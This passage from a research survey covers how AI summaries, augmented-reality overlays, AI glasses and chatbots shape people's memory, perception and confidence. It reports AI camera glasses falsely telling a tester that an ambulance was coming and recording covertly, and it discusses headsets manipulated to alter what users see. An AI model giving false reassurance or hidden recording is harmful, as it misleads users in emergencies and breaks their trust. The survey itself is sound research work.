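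The chatbot experiment also measured confidence, and people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, including the correct ones. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to tell which memories to doubt. Lower confidence would have made them less overconfident, but it would have helped them tell false memories from true ones only if they lost more confidence in the false ones.

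### When summaries improve memory

Summaries can also leave people better informed. Karell and colleagues (2025) had 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Those who read an AI-generated summary answered more factual questions correctly than those who read a human-written one. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Lynne Reder and John Anderson, which found that people recalled information better from summaries than from the full text.

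These findings fit with the experiment on road signs. A clear text helps people remember its content, whether or not the content is true. Karell and colleagues' result shows that replacing a human summariser with a language model needn't make readers worse informed. Human writers also leave things out and make mistakes, and they may be harder to follow. The result doesn't show that people learn more from AI than from the historical sources themselves, because the study compared one summary with another.

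Whether a summary helps memory on balance depends on how often it is wrong. Let *e* be the chance that a summary names the wrong sign, and *B* the share of people who would have been right without any summary. Using the figures from Sim and colleagues' experiment, reading the summary improves average accuracy when

(1 − *e*) × 83.6% + *e* × 44.8% > *B*

If *B* is 75%, the summary helps as long as *e* is below about 22%. If people's memory is already 83.6% accurate, even rare errors make them worse off on average. If it is only 64.2% accurate, a summary can be wrong almost half the time and still help. Summaries are therefore most useful for events that people remember badly, but people are also least able to notice mistakes about those events.

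The average also doesn't reflect how serious each error is. A witness might give 20 accurate details but get the road sign wrong, and the sign may be the only detail that determines who was at fault.

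## Errors in augmented sight

An overlay's errors should be easier to notice than a summary's, because the user often already has the unfiltered source in view. A traveller who sees the word "exit" floating over a door can also see the door, whereas someone reading a summary has to open the article to check it. However, this advantage depends on what the overlay does to the scene and where the user is looking.

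### Annotating, adding and removing

An overlay can annotate a view with text, arrows or outlines that nobody would mistake for part of the scene. It can also add realistic objects, such as a virtual chair that seems to stand on the real floor, or remove real ones, for example by covering a poster with an image of blank wall.

| Operation | Example | What the user can check by looking |
|---|---|---|
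| Annotating | A label that names a building | The building, unless the label covers it |
| Adding | A virtual chair with a shadow | The rest of the room, but perhaps not whether the chair is real |
| Removing | Blank wall in place of a poster | Nothing at the spot where the poster hangs |

Removing objects from view works best in headsets that film the scene and show the wearer the video, because software can change any part of it. Clear glasses only add light to the view, so they can cover an object with something bright but can't easily make it disappear.

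When does a virtual object stop looking like an annotation? Louis Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, bases his answer on distal attribution, the process by which the brain treats a sensation as coming from something in the outside world. A film projected on a wall may show people in a room, but viewers don't believe that the room continues behind the wall. The film stays an annotation. Rosenberg, who worked on an early augmented-reality system for the US Air Force in the 1990s, gives four conditions for a virtual object to become part of a person's model of the scene:

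- It keeps its place among the real objects in three dimensions, as precisely as people can perceive.
- The person can interact naturally with both real and virtual objects.
- Real and virtual objects affect each other in believable ways.
- Sight, sound, touch and the sense of body position agree in time. In the Air Force work, a delay of 70 milliseconds between senses could be enough to spoil the effect.

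The view must also change predictably as the person acts. If someone puts a virtual book on a real desk and it sinks through the surface, the book may stop seeming real. This consistency matters much more than picture quality. Rosenberg classes today's smart glasses as annotation, but thinks that Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 headsets go beyond annotation.

The criterion concerns what people perceive, which can differ from what they believe. A customer who uses a shop's app to place a virtual sofa in her living room knows the sofa isn't there, however solid it looks. And a plain text label can give her a false belief about a building even though she would never mistake the letters for part of the street. So Rosenberg's conditions help to predict when people will fail to notice that a filter has added something, but not whether they will believe an annotation.

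### Attentional tunnelling

Annotations can also make people overlook things in plain view. In experiments published in 1999 and 2001, the engineering psychologists Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens and their colleagues had people search simulated terrain for camouflaged military targets, such as tanks and soldiers. A head-mounted or hand-held display pointed to some of the targets. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear device, which mattered more than the other targets.

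The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but made them more likely to miss the unexpected one, a nuclear device, even though the display hadn't hidden it. People found what the cue pointed to and didn't look much further. This is attentional tunnelling, which means keeping attention on one thing longer than is sensible, given what else might need it.

In the 2001 experiment, Yeh and Wickens also varied how often the cue was right. When it was less reliable, people trusted it less and spread their attention more widely, so the cue both helped and harmed them less. Anyone can see that a cue pointing at empty ground is wrong, and people's trust at least roughly followed the cue's reliability. Users of a summary often can't adjust their trust this way.

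Whether an overlay makes its user safer depends on how many hazards it marks. Suppose a pedestrian notices 70% of hazards without an overlay. With it, she notices 90% of the hazards it marks but only 40% of the others. Let *m* be the share of hazards that the overlay marks. She notices more in total when

*m* × 20 > (1 − *m*) × 30

which means that *m* has to be above 60%. Below that, the overlay makes her less safe on average, even if every mark is correct. She may not realise this, because she will remember the hazards it showed her and won't know about most of those she missed.

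### An X-ray view and a flat map

An overlay can also make it harder to judge what is in view. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Evan Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) expected the opposite. People using a flat map have to work out how it corresponds to the building around them. The researchers thought an overlay would save them this effort and leave more attention for judging the AI's suggestions.

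Thirty-two people wore an Apple Vision Pro headset in a real two-floor building. In each trial, they had 20 seconds to choose which of four coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. Each metre of walking took one second, and each person in the queue took 15. A machine 30 metres' walk away with three people waiting would take 75 seconds, so an empty one 60 metres' walk away would be the better choice. The machines and queues were virtual, and participants saw them sometimes on a small map of the building and sometimes in an X-ray view that showed them at full size through the walls.

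In half of the trials, a simulated AI suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were for the best machine, two for a middling one and one for the worst. The score in the table is 1 for choosing the best machine, 0.5 for a middling one and 0 for the worst.

| | Flat map | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Overreliance, in trials out of eight | 0.72 | 1.41 |
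| Underreliance, in trials out of eight | 0.84 | 1.63 |

Three in eight suggestions were wrong, and participants followed about half of the wrong ones with the X-ray view and about a quarter with the map. Liu and colleagues stress this overreliance, and several participants told them that the AI's suggestions seemed more trustworthy when they appeared realistically in the building. But higher trust can't be the whole explanation, because it would have led participants to reject fewer good suggestions, and they rejected more with the X-ray view.

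The signal detection measures used earlier for readers of summaries also apply here, with the rejection of a wrong suggestion counted as a hit and the rejection of a right one as a false alarm. Sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.7 with the map and 0.5 with the X-ray view, while the response criterion is nearly the same. These figures are rough because they treat all participants as one person and because some underreliance trials involved replacing a middling suggestion with the worst machine. Still, they suggest that the X-ray view mainly made people worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

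The interviews help to explain why. A machine just behind a wall looked close even if the way to it led down a corridor and up the stairs. The researchers had placed all four machines at the same straight-line distance, so participants could not use apparent closeness to choose between them. Figures in the queues also overlapped, which made them hard to count. With the map, 22 of the 32 participants said they usually chose a machine before looking at the suggestion, but many started from the suggestion when they used the X-ray view. Similarly, the shoppers in Wang and colleagues' experiment gave a summary more weight when they read it first.

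Relying on the AI was partly sensible in these conditions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 0.75, which is better than most people scored on their own with the X-ray view, but worse than most scored with the map. The X-ray overlay caused the harm by weakening people's own judgement, which made an unreliable AI worth following.

On a seven-point scale, participants were about as sure of their choices with the X-ray view as with the map, and about as sure with AI as without it. Because these ratings aren't probabilities, they can't show how overconfident people were. But if participants' confidence had followed their accuracy, they would have given lower ratings with the X-ray view.

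The X-ray view was good for finding a place, although it was bad for comparing places. After each choice, the researchers switched the display off and asked participants to point to the machine. The typical participant pointed the wrong way about 8% of the time with the map and almost never with the X-ray view. The participants were young, new to X-ray views and under time pressure. Some of the disadvantage might disappear with practice or a better design, such as printing the walking distance beside each machine.

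### Comparing an overlay with the scene

People who use an overlay in their own neighbourhood have more time and knowledge to check it. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a phone app called NavSight to 12 people aged 25 to 88 with low vision, who have lost part of their sight but still rely on the rest. The app recognises 21 kinds of outdoor object, such as kerbs, poles and cars, and marks them on the phone's live camera picture. Users choose which objects to mark and how, such as with a coloured outline or a semi-transparent fill. Participants used the app for about a week and filled in a survey each day.

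All 12 users noticed recognition errors by comparing the app's marks with what they could see themselves. One also expected pavement to appear as a straight or curved strip, so he knew something was wrong when he saw scattered patches of colour. The app made many errors, such as marking reflections in puddles and sunlit patches of grass under trees as pavement.

This is good evidence against general versions of premise 2, that a filter's output gives few clues to its errors, and premise 3, that filters make comparison rarer. An overlay can leave its unfiltered source in view, so that users compare the two continually with almost no effort. This is an advantage over a summary, which replaces its source on the page.

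The advantage depends on how the overlay looks. The app sometimes treated a step as part of the pavement, which is a filter commission. When it marked the area with a solid fill, the colour also hid the change in height that would have revealed the error. An outline can be wrong in the same way, but it leaves the step visible. One participant switched from solid fills to outlines after three days because the fills covered the objects she wanted to see.

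Sometimes the marks helped people find hazards that the app couldn't recognise. It coloured only the surface of the pavement, so a crack or a metal cord appeared as a gap in the colour, and three participants learned to watch for these gaps. Omissions are not usually visible in the output, but these were because the overlay covered a continuous surface, whereas a missing outline around a car leaves no gap to notice.

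Participants were worse at judging the app's accuracy. One concluded that it had become more accurate after she changed from fills to outlines. Wu and colleagues describe this setting as changing how objects look on the screen without affecting recognition, so she had probably just begun to see more of what was there. Two others believed that the app recognised objects better when they selected fewer of them. Another two lost trust because they couldn't find a pattern in the errors. The app had marked a drink bottle as a pole and ignored a bench nearby. Losing trust was reasonable, since someone who can't predict where a tool will fail has to be careful with all of its output.

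Everyone noticed errors, but that also doesn't show that anyone noticed most of them. When the researchers tested the recognition software on a set of street images, it missed 17% of cars, 25% of pedestrians and 79% of crosswalks. In use, the app processes a moving picture, so it might catch in one frame what it missed in the last. But a user can tell that the app has missed a crosswalk only if she can see the crosswalk herself. For two participants, the app recognised objects only within the range of their own eyesight, so its errors were easy to spot but it wasn't very useful. One of them rated its accuracy 5 out of 5 but its helpfulness no higher than 2. Another participant was glad of a warning about a car that she would otherwise not have seen, and she might never have known if the app had missed it.

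The experience of these users also fits the research on tunnelling. Eight of them said that the app divided their attention between the screen and the surroundings, and three felt less aware of hazards that it didn't mark. "When I'm watching the phone, I'm not watching where my feet are going," one said. A man in his eighties solved the problem by stopping at junctions and driveways to scan the scene, then putting the phone away before he walked on. Others found the screen less distracting after a few days. Several thought that glasses would help by putting the marks in their line of sight. Glasses would spare them from looking down, but people using Yeh and Wickens's head-mounted cues still missed unexpected targets, even though those cues were in their line of sight too.

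Nobody reported a fall or an injury while using the app. Eight of the 12 found it at least somewhat helpful and felt at least somewhat safe. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the app prevented accidents or caused them.

### What current AI glasses get wrong

Many AI glasses on sale in 2026 work differently from NavSight. They have a camera and an assistant that answers questions about what the camera captures, often by voice, and some can also show text on a small display. A spoken answer doesn't cover any of the wearer's view, but it can easily be about something the wearer can't see.

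On 19 November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, which also supervises AI, advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use. It had examined six pairs and tested two of them extensively in simulated situations. *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (Leudal.nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that when a tester asked for help with a resuscitation, one pair said several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called one. The glasses also made mistakes reading medicine leaflets and interpreting extreme weather warnings. The regulator concluded that the glasses can sound convincing while giving wrong or even dangerous information.

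A wearer who is told that an ambulance is on its way cannot check this by looking, because a street without an ambulance looks the same whether one is coming or not. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) points out that the wearer could wrongly think there was no need to call 112, the emergency number. The wearer could check the claim by making that call, which takes seconds. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, the call would be worth making even if such claims were almost always true, but a wearer who believes the claim sees no reason to make it.

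The regulator hasn't named the brands it tested. The reports of its tests don't give the number of questions asked, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The advice is also based partly on problems with recording. Most of the glasses kept recording after the testers had covered the recording light, and one pair recorded without its wearer noticing, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). The regulator can fine companies for unlawful use of data but can't ban the glasses by itself, according to InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026).

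The leaflet errors are different because a wearer with good eyesight can check the leaflet herself, although she probably wouldn't have used the glasses to read it. The regulator sees real value in the glasses for people with low vision or difficulty reading, but these people are the least able to catch a wrong dose by checking the leaflet.

### How blind people check a description

A blind person who asks an AI what is in a photograph can't compare the answer with the picture. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) found that blind people trusted automatic captions a good deal, even when the captions didn't fit the rest of a post. The mismatch was a clue to the error, but people often filled in details to reconcile the two. For example, if a friend writes about her new job and the caption describes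 a dog on a beach, a reader might suppose that she is celebrating with a trip to the sea.

Captions in 2017 were short and often vague, and people who depend on such tools have since developed ways of testing them. For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about how they deal with errors. The participants experimented with the tools, used their other senses, compared one device or app with another and chose when to involve a sighted person.

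Users can check a filter's output against the unfiltered source with a different sense. Suppose an app tells a man that the tin in his hand contains chopped tomatoes. He can shake it, feel its size and remember what he bought. If he still doubts the answer, he can photograph the tin again from another angle. An error caused by glare or a badly aimed camera will often change with the second picture, while a correct answer will usually stay the same.

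Each method misses some errors. Touch can't reveal a use-by date or the colour of a shirt. A second photograph doesn't help if the app misreads that kind of label every time. A second app may run on the same language model as the first, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A sighted person is the most dependable check for many purposes, but asking one takes time and means giving up some privacy, and many people use the apps because they would rather not ask.

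Blind users can check some of the facts in a description easily and others only with difficulty. They may know which are which better than sighted users do, since they have to decide every day what to check. But they can't find out what a description leaves out by listening to it more carefully. If an app describes a living room without mentioning the cable across the floor, they may discover the cable when their cane or foot hits it.

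### Deliberate manipulation

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but someone who controls another person's headset could deliberately choose changes that are hard to notice. In a laboratory study, *Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks in Mixed Reality*, Cheng and colleagues (2023) interfered with what people saw or heard while they did simple tasks in a mixed-reality headset. The interference could affect how people performed, and participants differed in whether they noticed it and what they thought was happening.

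How users explain an error matters as much as whether they notice it. A wearer who sees an object flicker may blame the battery, the software or her own tired eyes. This is reasonable, since all three are more common causes than an attacker. But it also means an attacker can pass off manipulation as an ordinary fault, which becomes easier the more faults a device has.

Advertisers are more likely than criminals to manipulate what users see. Rosenberg describes a user who sees an advert for a sports bar a few blocks ahead on a passer-by's shirt. Other people in the street might see a different shirt. He proposes that the law require sponsored objects to look different from real ones, for instance by glowing or shimmering. This scenario is a forecast, and Rosenberg reports no experiment on how many people such an advert would deceive.

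A glow would show the wearer that the filter has added something, but not whether the bar is any good. It also wouldn't reveal removals. If a chain of bars paid to have the filter hide a rival's sign, there would be no object to glow, and the wearer would see an ordinary wall. A rule about removals would have to require a mark where something is missing, like the blacked-out text in a censored document.

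### Edited photographs and memory

After a scene is over, people check what it looked like mainly from memory and photographs, and AI can alter both. Phones can now remove strangers from a holiday picture, change the sky or turn a still photograph into a short video.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested how AI-edited images and AI-generated videos affect memory. They showed 200 people a set of images, gave them an unrelated task and then showed them a second set. A control group of 50 saw the same images again, unedited. The other three groups saw AI-edited images, AI-generated videos made from the original images, or AI-generated videos made from edited images. People who saw edited images reported more false memories than the control group. Videos made from edited images had the strongest effect, with 2.05 times as many false memories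 as the control group.

Elizabeth Loftus, who discovered the misinformation effect, was one of the researchers, and the result extends that effect from words to pictures. People who had seen the videos of edited images had more false memories than the control group and were 1.19 times as confident in them as the control group was in its own. In the earlier chatbot experiment, people with false memories had become less sure of themselves, which at least gave some warning.

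The ratios don't show how common false memories were, since a rise from 10% to about 20% and a rise from 40% to about 80% would both count as 2.05 times as many. The interval was also short, and the effect could be larger over years if people forget the original scene and keep looking at the edited picture. But people know their own wedding much better than a stranger's photographs, and someone who edited a picture herself may remember doing so.

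Users can check a live overlay against the scene in front of them, but by the time they look at an edited photograph, the scene no longer exists. The picture contains no trace of a person the software removed, and a memory that the picture has altered will seem to confirm it. Users who keep the original file can quickly find such changes by comparing the two versions.

### A lens that interprets the scene first

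In each of these cases, the person sees the scene without the filter at some point. In a thought experiment that removes this moment, a contact lens recognises whatever is in front of its wearer and changes the view before she is aware of it. It adds and removes things as realistically as Rosenberg's conditions require. If it classifies a stranger as hostile, it makes his face look slightly harder. She never sees the unaltered face, so she seems to have nothing to compare the altered one with.

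The simplest test is to take the lens out. If the lens alters one face in five and the wearer would recognise a change when she saw it, by the earlier formula she needs to look at only 14 faces with and without the lens for a 95% chance of catching an altered one. The thought experiment is therefore frightening mainly for a lens that people can't or won't remove, which may be the case for a wearer who depends on it for her eyesight or would feel lost without its directions.

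A user who can't take the lens out will still discover some errors when acting on what she sees brings her into contact with the facts. If the lens hides a step, she stumbles, and if it adds a chair, she can't sit on it. But acting on an error can also keep her from discovering it. If the lens makes a friendly stranger look hostile, she crosses the street and never finds out that he was friendly. If she frowns at him first, he may frown back, and her own behaviour will have produced evidence for the error.

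Philosophers who write about augmented reality have raised three worries that apply to AI filters on sight: that virtual objects will distract people, that they will deceive them, and that people with different devices will end up with different information about the world. If virtual objects look exactly like real ones, a wearer may start to doubt everything she sees, a problem some of these philosophers call augmented scepticism.

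If one object in a thousand is virtual, a wearer who is 99.9% sure that each object is real is perfectly calibrated and has no reason for general doubt. But she lacks discrimination, because she can't tell which object is virtual. This matters little if the object is a vase, but it could be dangerous if it is a green traffic light. She could check most things within reach by touching them, but she would need another way to check traffic lights, distant signs and faces.

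The third worry is that differing filters make it harder for people to share a picture of the world, but these differences also give people evidence that a filter is at work. Suppose two friends wear lenses from different makers, each wrong about one object in ten, and the errors are unrelated. Exactly one friend will be wrong about 18% of objects, and both will be wrong about only 1%, so comparing what they see will reveal most of the errors. If both wear the same lens and it shows them the same things, they will both be wrong about the same 10% of objects and will never disagree.

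Arguably, none of this is new, because natural perception is a filter too. Rosenberg observes that when a hiker puts her walking stick into soft mud, the sensation comes from the stick pressing on her hand, but she perceives soft ground ahead. Her brain interprets the signal before she is aware of it, just as the lens would. The brain's interpretation can also be wrong. In a car wash, Rosenberg often feels his parked car move, although he knows that only the rollers are moving.

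The eyes even omit things without any sign that something is missing. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people don't see a hole there. Nobody noticed the blind spot until the French physicist Edme Mariotte demonstrated it with a deliberate test in the 1660s. If the argument for pessimism ruled out calibrated trust in a filter, it would also rule out calibrated trust in one's own eyes.

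The objection is right that interpreting a scene before the user is aware of it isn't what makes the lens dangerous. People can reasonably trust their eyes because they have other ways to check what they see. The hiker learns whether the ground is soft when she takes her next step. Someone who bumps into a table in a dark room learns that it is solid, and Rosenberg notes that if their leg passed through it, the table would at once stop seeming real. Other people can also help by looking at the same scene from another position and saying when they disagree.

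But this reply is a better defence of perception than of the lens. Action and other people quickly correct mistakes about tables and mud, but they are much less effective against mistakes about strangers' intentions, with or without a lens. A filter that slants such judgements therefore adds to an error that people already have trouble correcting. Human eyes also have no outside owner who gains from what they show. And they change slowly, so a driver who has learned over twenty years that she misjudges distances in fog can use that knowledge next winter. What she learns about a lens may no longer be true after its next software update.

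## Confidence in the filter and in oneself

People who can't check a filter's answer have to judge how likely the filter is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves. A student who is 60% sure that a battle took place in 1643 should accept a chatbot's answer of 1644 if the chatbot is right 90% of the time on such questions, but not if it is right only 40% of the time. If she misjudges either figure, she will accept some answers she should reject or reject some she should accept.

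### How sure the model is and how sure readers are

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it computes a probability for each option. The probability of the chosen option often indicates fairly well whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information users miss. In their first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

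The researchers measured calibration with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into groups by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Because every gap counts as positive, overconfidence in one group can't cancel out underconfidence in another.

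They measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (points) | The model's probabilities | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
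| | Readers of ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| | Readers of matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | The model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| | Readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers of ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, although the models' probabilities separated them fairly well. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at telling them apart. This further supports premise 2 of the argument for pessimism, that fluent output gives few clues.

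The calibration figures need more caution because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. GPT-4o was right on 85% of a large set of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment. A reader who correctly believed that GPT-4o usually got 85% right would have looked 22 points overconfident. The selection of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions, yet had the worst-calibrated readers.

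A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 typically had 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident, apparently because they took length as a sign of quality, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

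Wording also strongly affected people's confidence, which was lowest when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and highest when it began with "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's probabilities, the researchers kept only the ratings where the randomly assigned wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" those above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" anything higher. As the table shows, both calibration and discrimination improved.

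The researchers chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger. But for GPT-3.5, even the average over all the cut-offs they tried (a calibration error of 20.3 points and an AUC of 0.65) was better than the result with ordinary explanations.

Matched wording didn't help people answer the exam questions themselves. When they rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. They had better information about which answers to doubt but lacked the knowledge to correct them. Outside the experiment, a reader who knows which answers are doubtful can look those up first.

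### Words that express confidence

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. But matching words to probabilities is also difficult because people and models may understand the words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rate probability words as stronger than people do. If a model uses "probably" to report an 80% chance and a reader takes it to mean 70%, she will be 10 points less confident than she should be. This would be the opposite of the usual overconfidence, though a model may not use the words the way it rates them.

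How often a model is wrong when it sounds certain also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models from 2024 answer the same 7,494 questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and include a phrase in each answer to show how certain they were. When GPT-4o used its strongest wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was still wrong 15% of the time, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. It was wrong on about 22% of all the questions, so the answers with its strongest wording were a little more likely to be right. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whichever wording they used.

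GPT-4o used more tentative wording in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were also more likely to rely on a tentative answer in Japanese. This may be a sensible adjustment, since Japanese speakers often use phrases like "I think" even when they are fairly sure. A company therefore can't make its product equally cautious in every language by translating the same phrases.

Language models rarely add a phrase about how certain an answer is unless someone asks for one, and people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. "The capital of Kiribati is Tarawa" sounds like a fact, but adding "I'm certain" reminds the reader that it could be wrong.

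### Failing to notice false confidence

Some AI systems display a percentage instead, which avoids the ambiguity of words but can still be wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people notice when it is. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer with its stated confidence, and then decided whether to change their own.

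The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten photographs without feedback, the researchers asked participants whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would produce. Most thought the AI was well calibrated.

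Participants could hardly have done better. Without feedback, they could only compare the AI's answers with their own, and people working alone were right about 65% of the time. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree with an AI that was right 70% of the time on 51% of the photographs, and with one that was right 80% of the time on 56%. Over ten photographs, the difference is half a photograph. Even with perfect feedback, a person would need roughly 140 answers to reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 70% from a claimed 80%. The result is evidence that people assume a stated percentage is accurate, not that they are careless.

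This assumption made people less accurate on the 30 photographs that followed. The well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while the overconfident one raised it by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. People with the overconfident AI followed more of its wrong advice, and people with the underconfident AI rejected more of its right advice. All three groups received equally accurate advice, so only the stated confidence could explain the difference.

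### Searching online and feeling knowledgeable

Using a filter may also change how much people think they know. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil asked some participants to look up explanations online. Everyone then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as how tornadoes form, without help. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

The effect remained when the researchers controlled for the time people spent and what they read, and even when a search found nothing useful. Searchers also expected their brains to be more active while they answered, which suggests they weren't just counting the internet as part of their ability. According to Fisher and colleagues, people mistake information they can easily look up for knowledge in their own heads.

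Other researchers have repeated the basic finding. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found across four experiments that people who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who read the same explanations without searching. The ease of searching may be part of the reason. Hamilton and Qi, in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding*, found that people became more confident in their knowledge when a search gave them answers more quickly. AI Overviews, which answer a question without a further click, might strengthen this effect.

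But a higher rating isn't necessarily an overestimate. The 2015 experiments didn't test whether participants could answer the questions, so those who hadn't searched might have been too modest. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, Mattes and Pieschl (2022) had 166 people write explanations, some with the internet and some without. Two people who didn't know which explanations had been written with the internet marked them on a seven-category scale. Participants predicted the quality of their explanations before writing them and rated it afterwards.

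Before writing, people overestimated their explanations by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 points without it; afterwards, they did so by 0.55 and 0.25 points. The extra overestimation with the internet is less than a fifth of a standard deviation, compared with half a standard deviation in Pieschl's earlier study. Unlike the 2015 experiments, this result concerns what people wrote with the internet open, so it doesn't show that they would overrate what they could write without it.

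### Scores and self-assessment with AI help

A chatbot can do much more of the work than a search engine, so it could make self-assessment harder. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that the quality of someone's unaided work is good evidence of their competence, but a novice using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's. A trainee lawyer who reads a good contract she drafted with a chatbot learns little about how well she could draft one alone.

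The best-known experiment on this is reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later published as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. Participants answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, with GPT-4o in a window beside the questions, then guessed how many they had got right. In the first study, 246 people averaged 13.0 correct answers but guessed 16.5. The second study added a group without AI and offered everyone a small bonus for an accurate guess.

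| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 245 | 207 |
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average guess of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second study, ChatGPT improved people's scores but not their ability to assess themselves. With or without it, people overestimated their scores by almost four questions and were equally poor at telling which of their answers were right. The first study had suggested that AI use made people more overconfident, but it compared AI users with participants in an older experiment by other researchers. The second study's comparison is more reliable because it was made within one experiment.

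The reason for the overestimate may have changed, however. In the first study, participants thought afterwards that ChatGPT would have scored about 17.7 on its own, when it actually averaged 13.65. (Their true average guess was probably slightly lower, since the spread of the answers shows that some people entered impossible numbers above 20.) They overrated ChatGPT by about as much as they overrated their own assisted scores. More than half said they had relied on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and copying out the answer. These people may have overestimated their own scores mostly because they overestimated ChatGPT.

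They seem to have been more modest about what they could do alone. After using ChatGPT, they guessed that they would have scored 11.6 without it. That is about two questions more than the second study's unaided group actually scored (9.7), but that group overestimated its own score by twice as much. The comparison is rough because it crosses two studies and because guessing your score on a hypothetical test is different from guessing it on a test you have just taken. Still, there is no sign here that people mistook ChatGPT's ability for their own.

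Without AI, the lowest scorers overestimated themselves much more than the highest scorers did, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. With ChatGPT, this pattern was weaker, and in the researchers' statistical model it disappeared. This is probably because ChatGPT gave everyone similar answers, so scores varied less. It doesn't mean that weaker participants judged themselves more accurately.

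People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. The correlation was only about 0.2, and people rated their own knowledge, so it may partly reflect a general tendency to rate oneself highly. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use these systems well. In Yazan and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants who knew more about AI were better at rejecting a chatbot's wrong answers.

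Misjudging one's own ability matters most when the help goes away. Fernandes and colleagues describe a study by Bastani and colleagues (2024) in which students with ChatGPT did 48% better in maths practice, but 17% worse than a control group in an exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds that students who had practised with unrestricted access did not recognise this decline. In its own experiment with 704 learners, however, participants slightly underestimated their final test scores whether or not they had practised with AI. Overconfidence after AI use is therefore not inevitable, and may depend on what people are learning and how they use the tool.

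### When experience teaches an error rate

Users can learn a filter's error rate from experience only if they get feedback that arrives soon enough, covers the answers they accepted as well as those they doubted, and comes from outside the filter. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in the accuracy of people's self-judgements when they routinely hand work to AI without evaluating themselves, and names lack of feedback as one cause.

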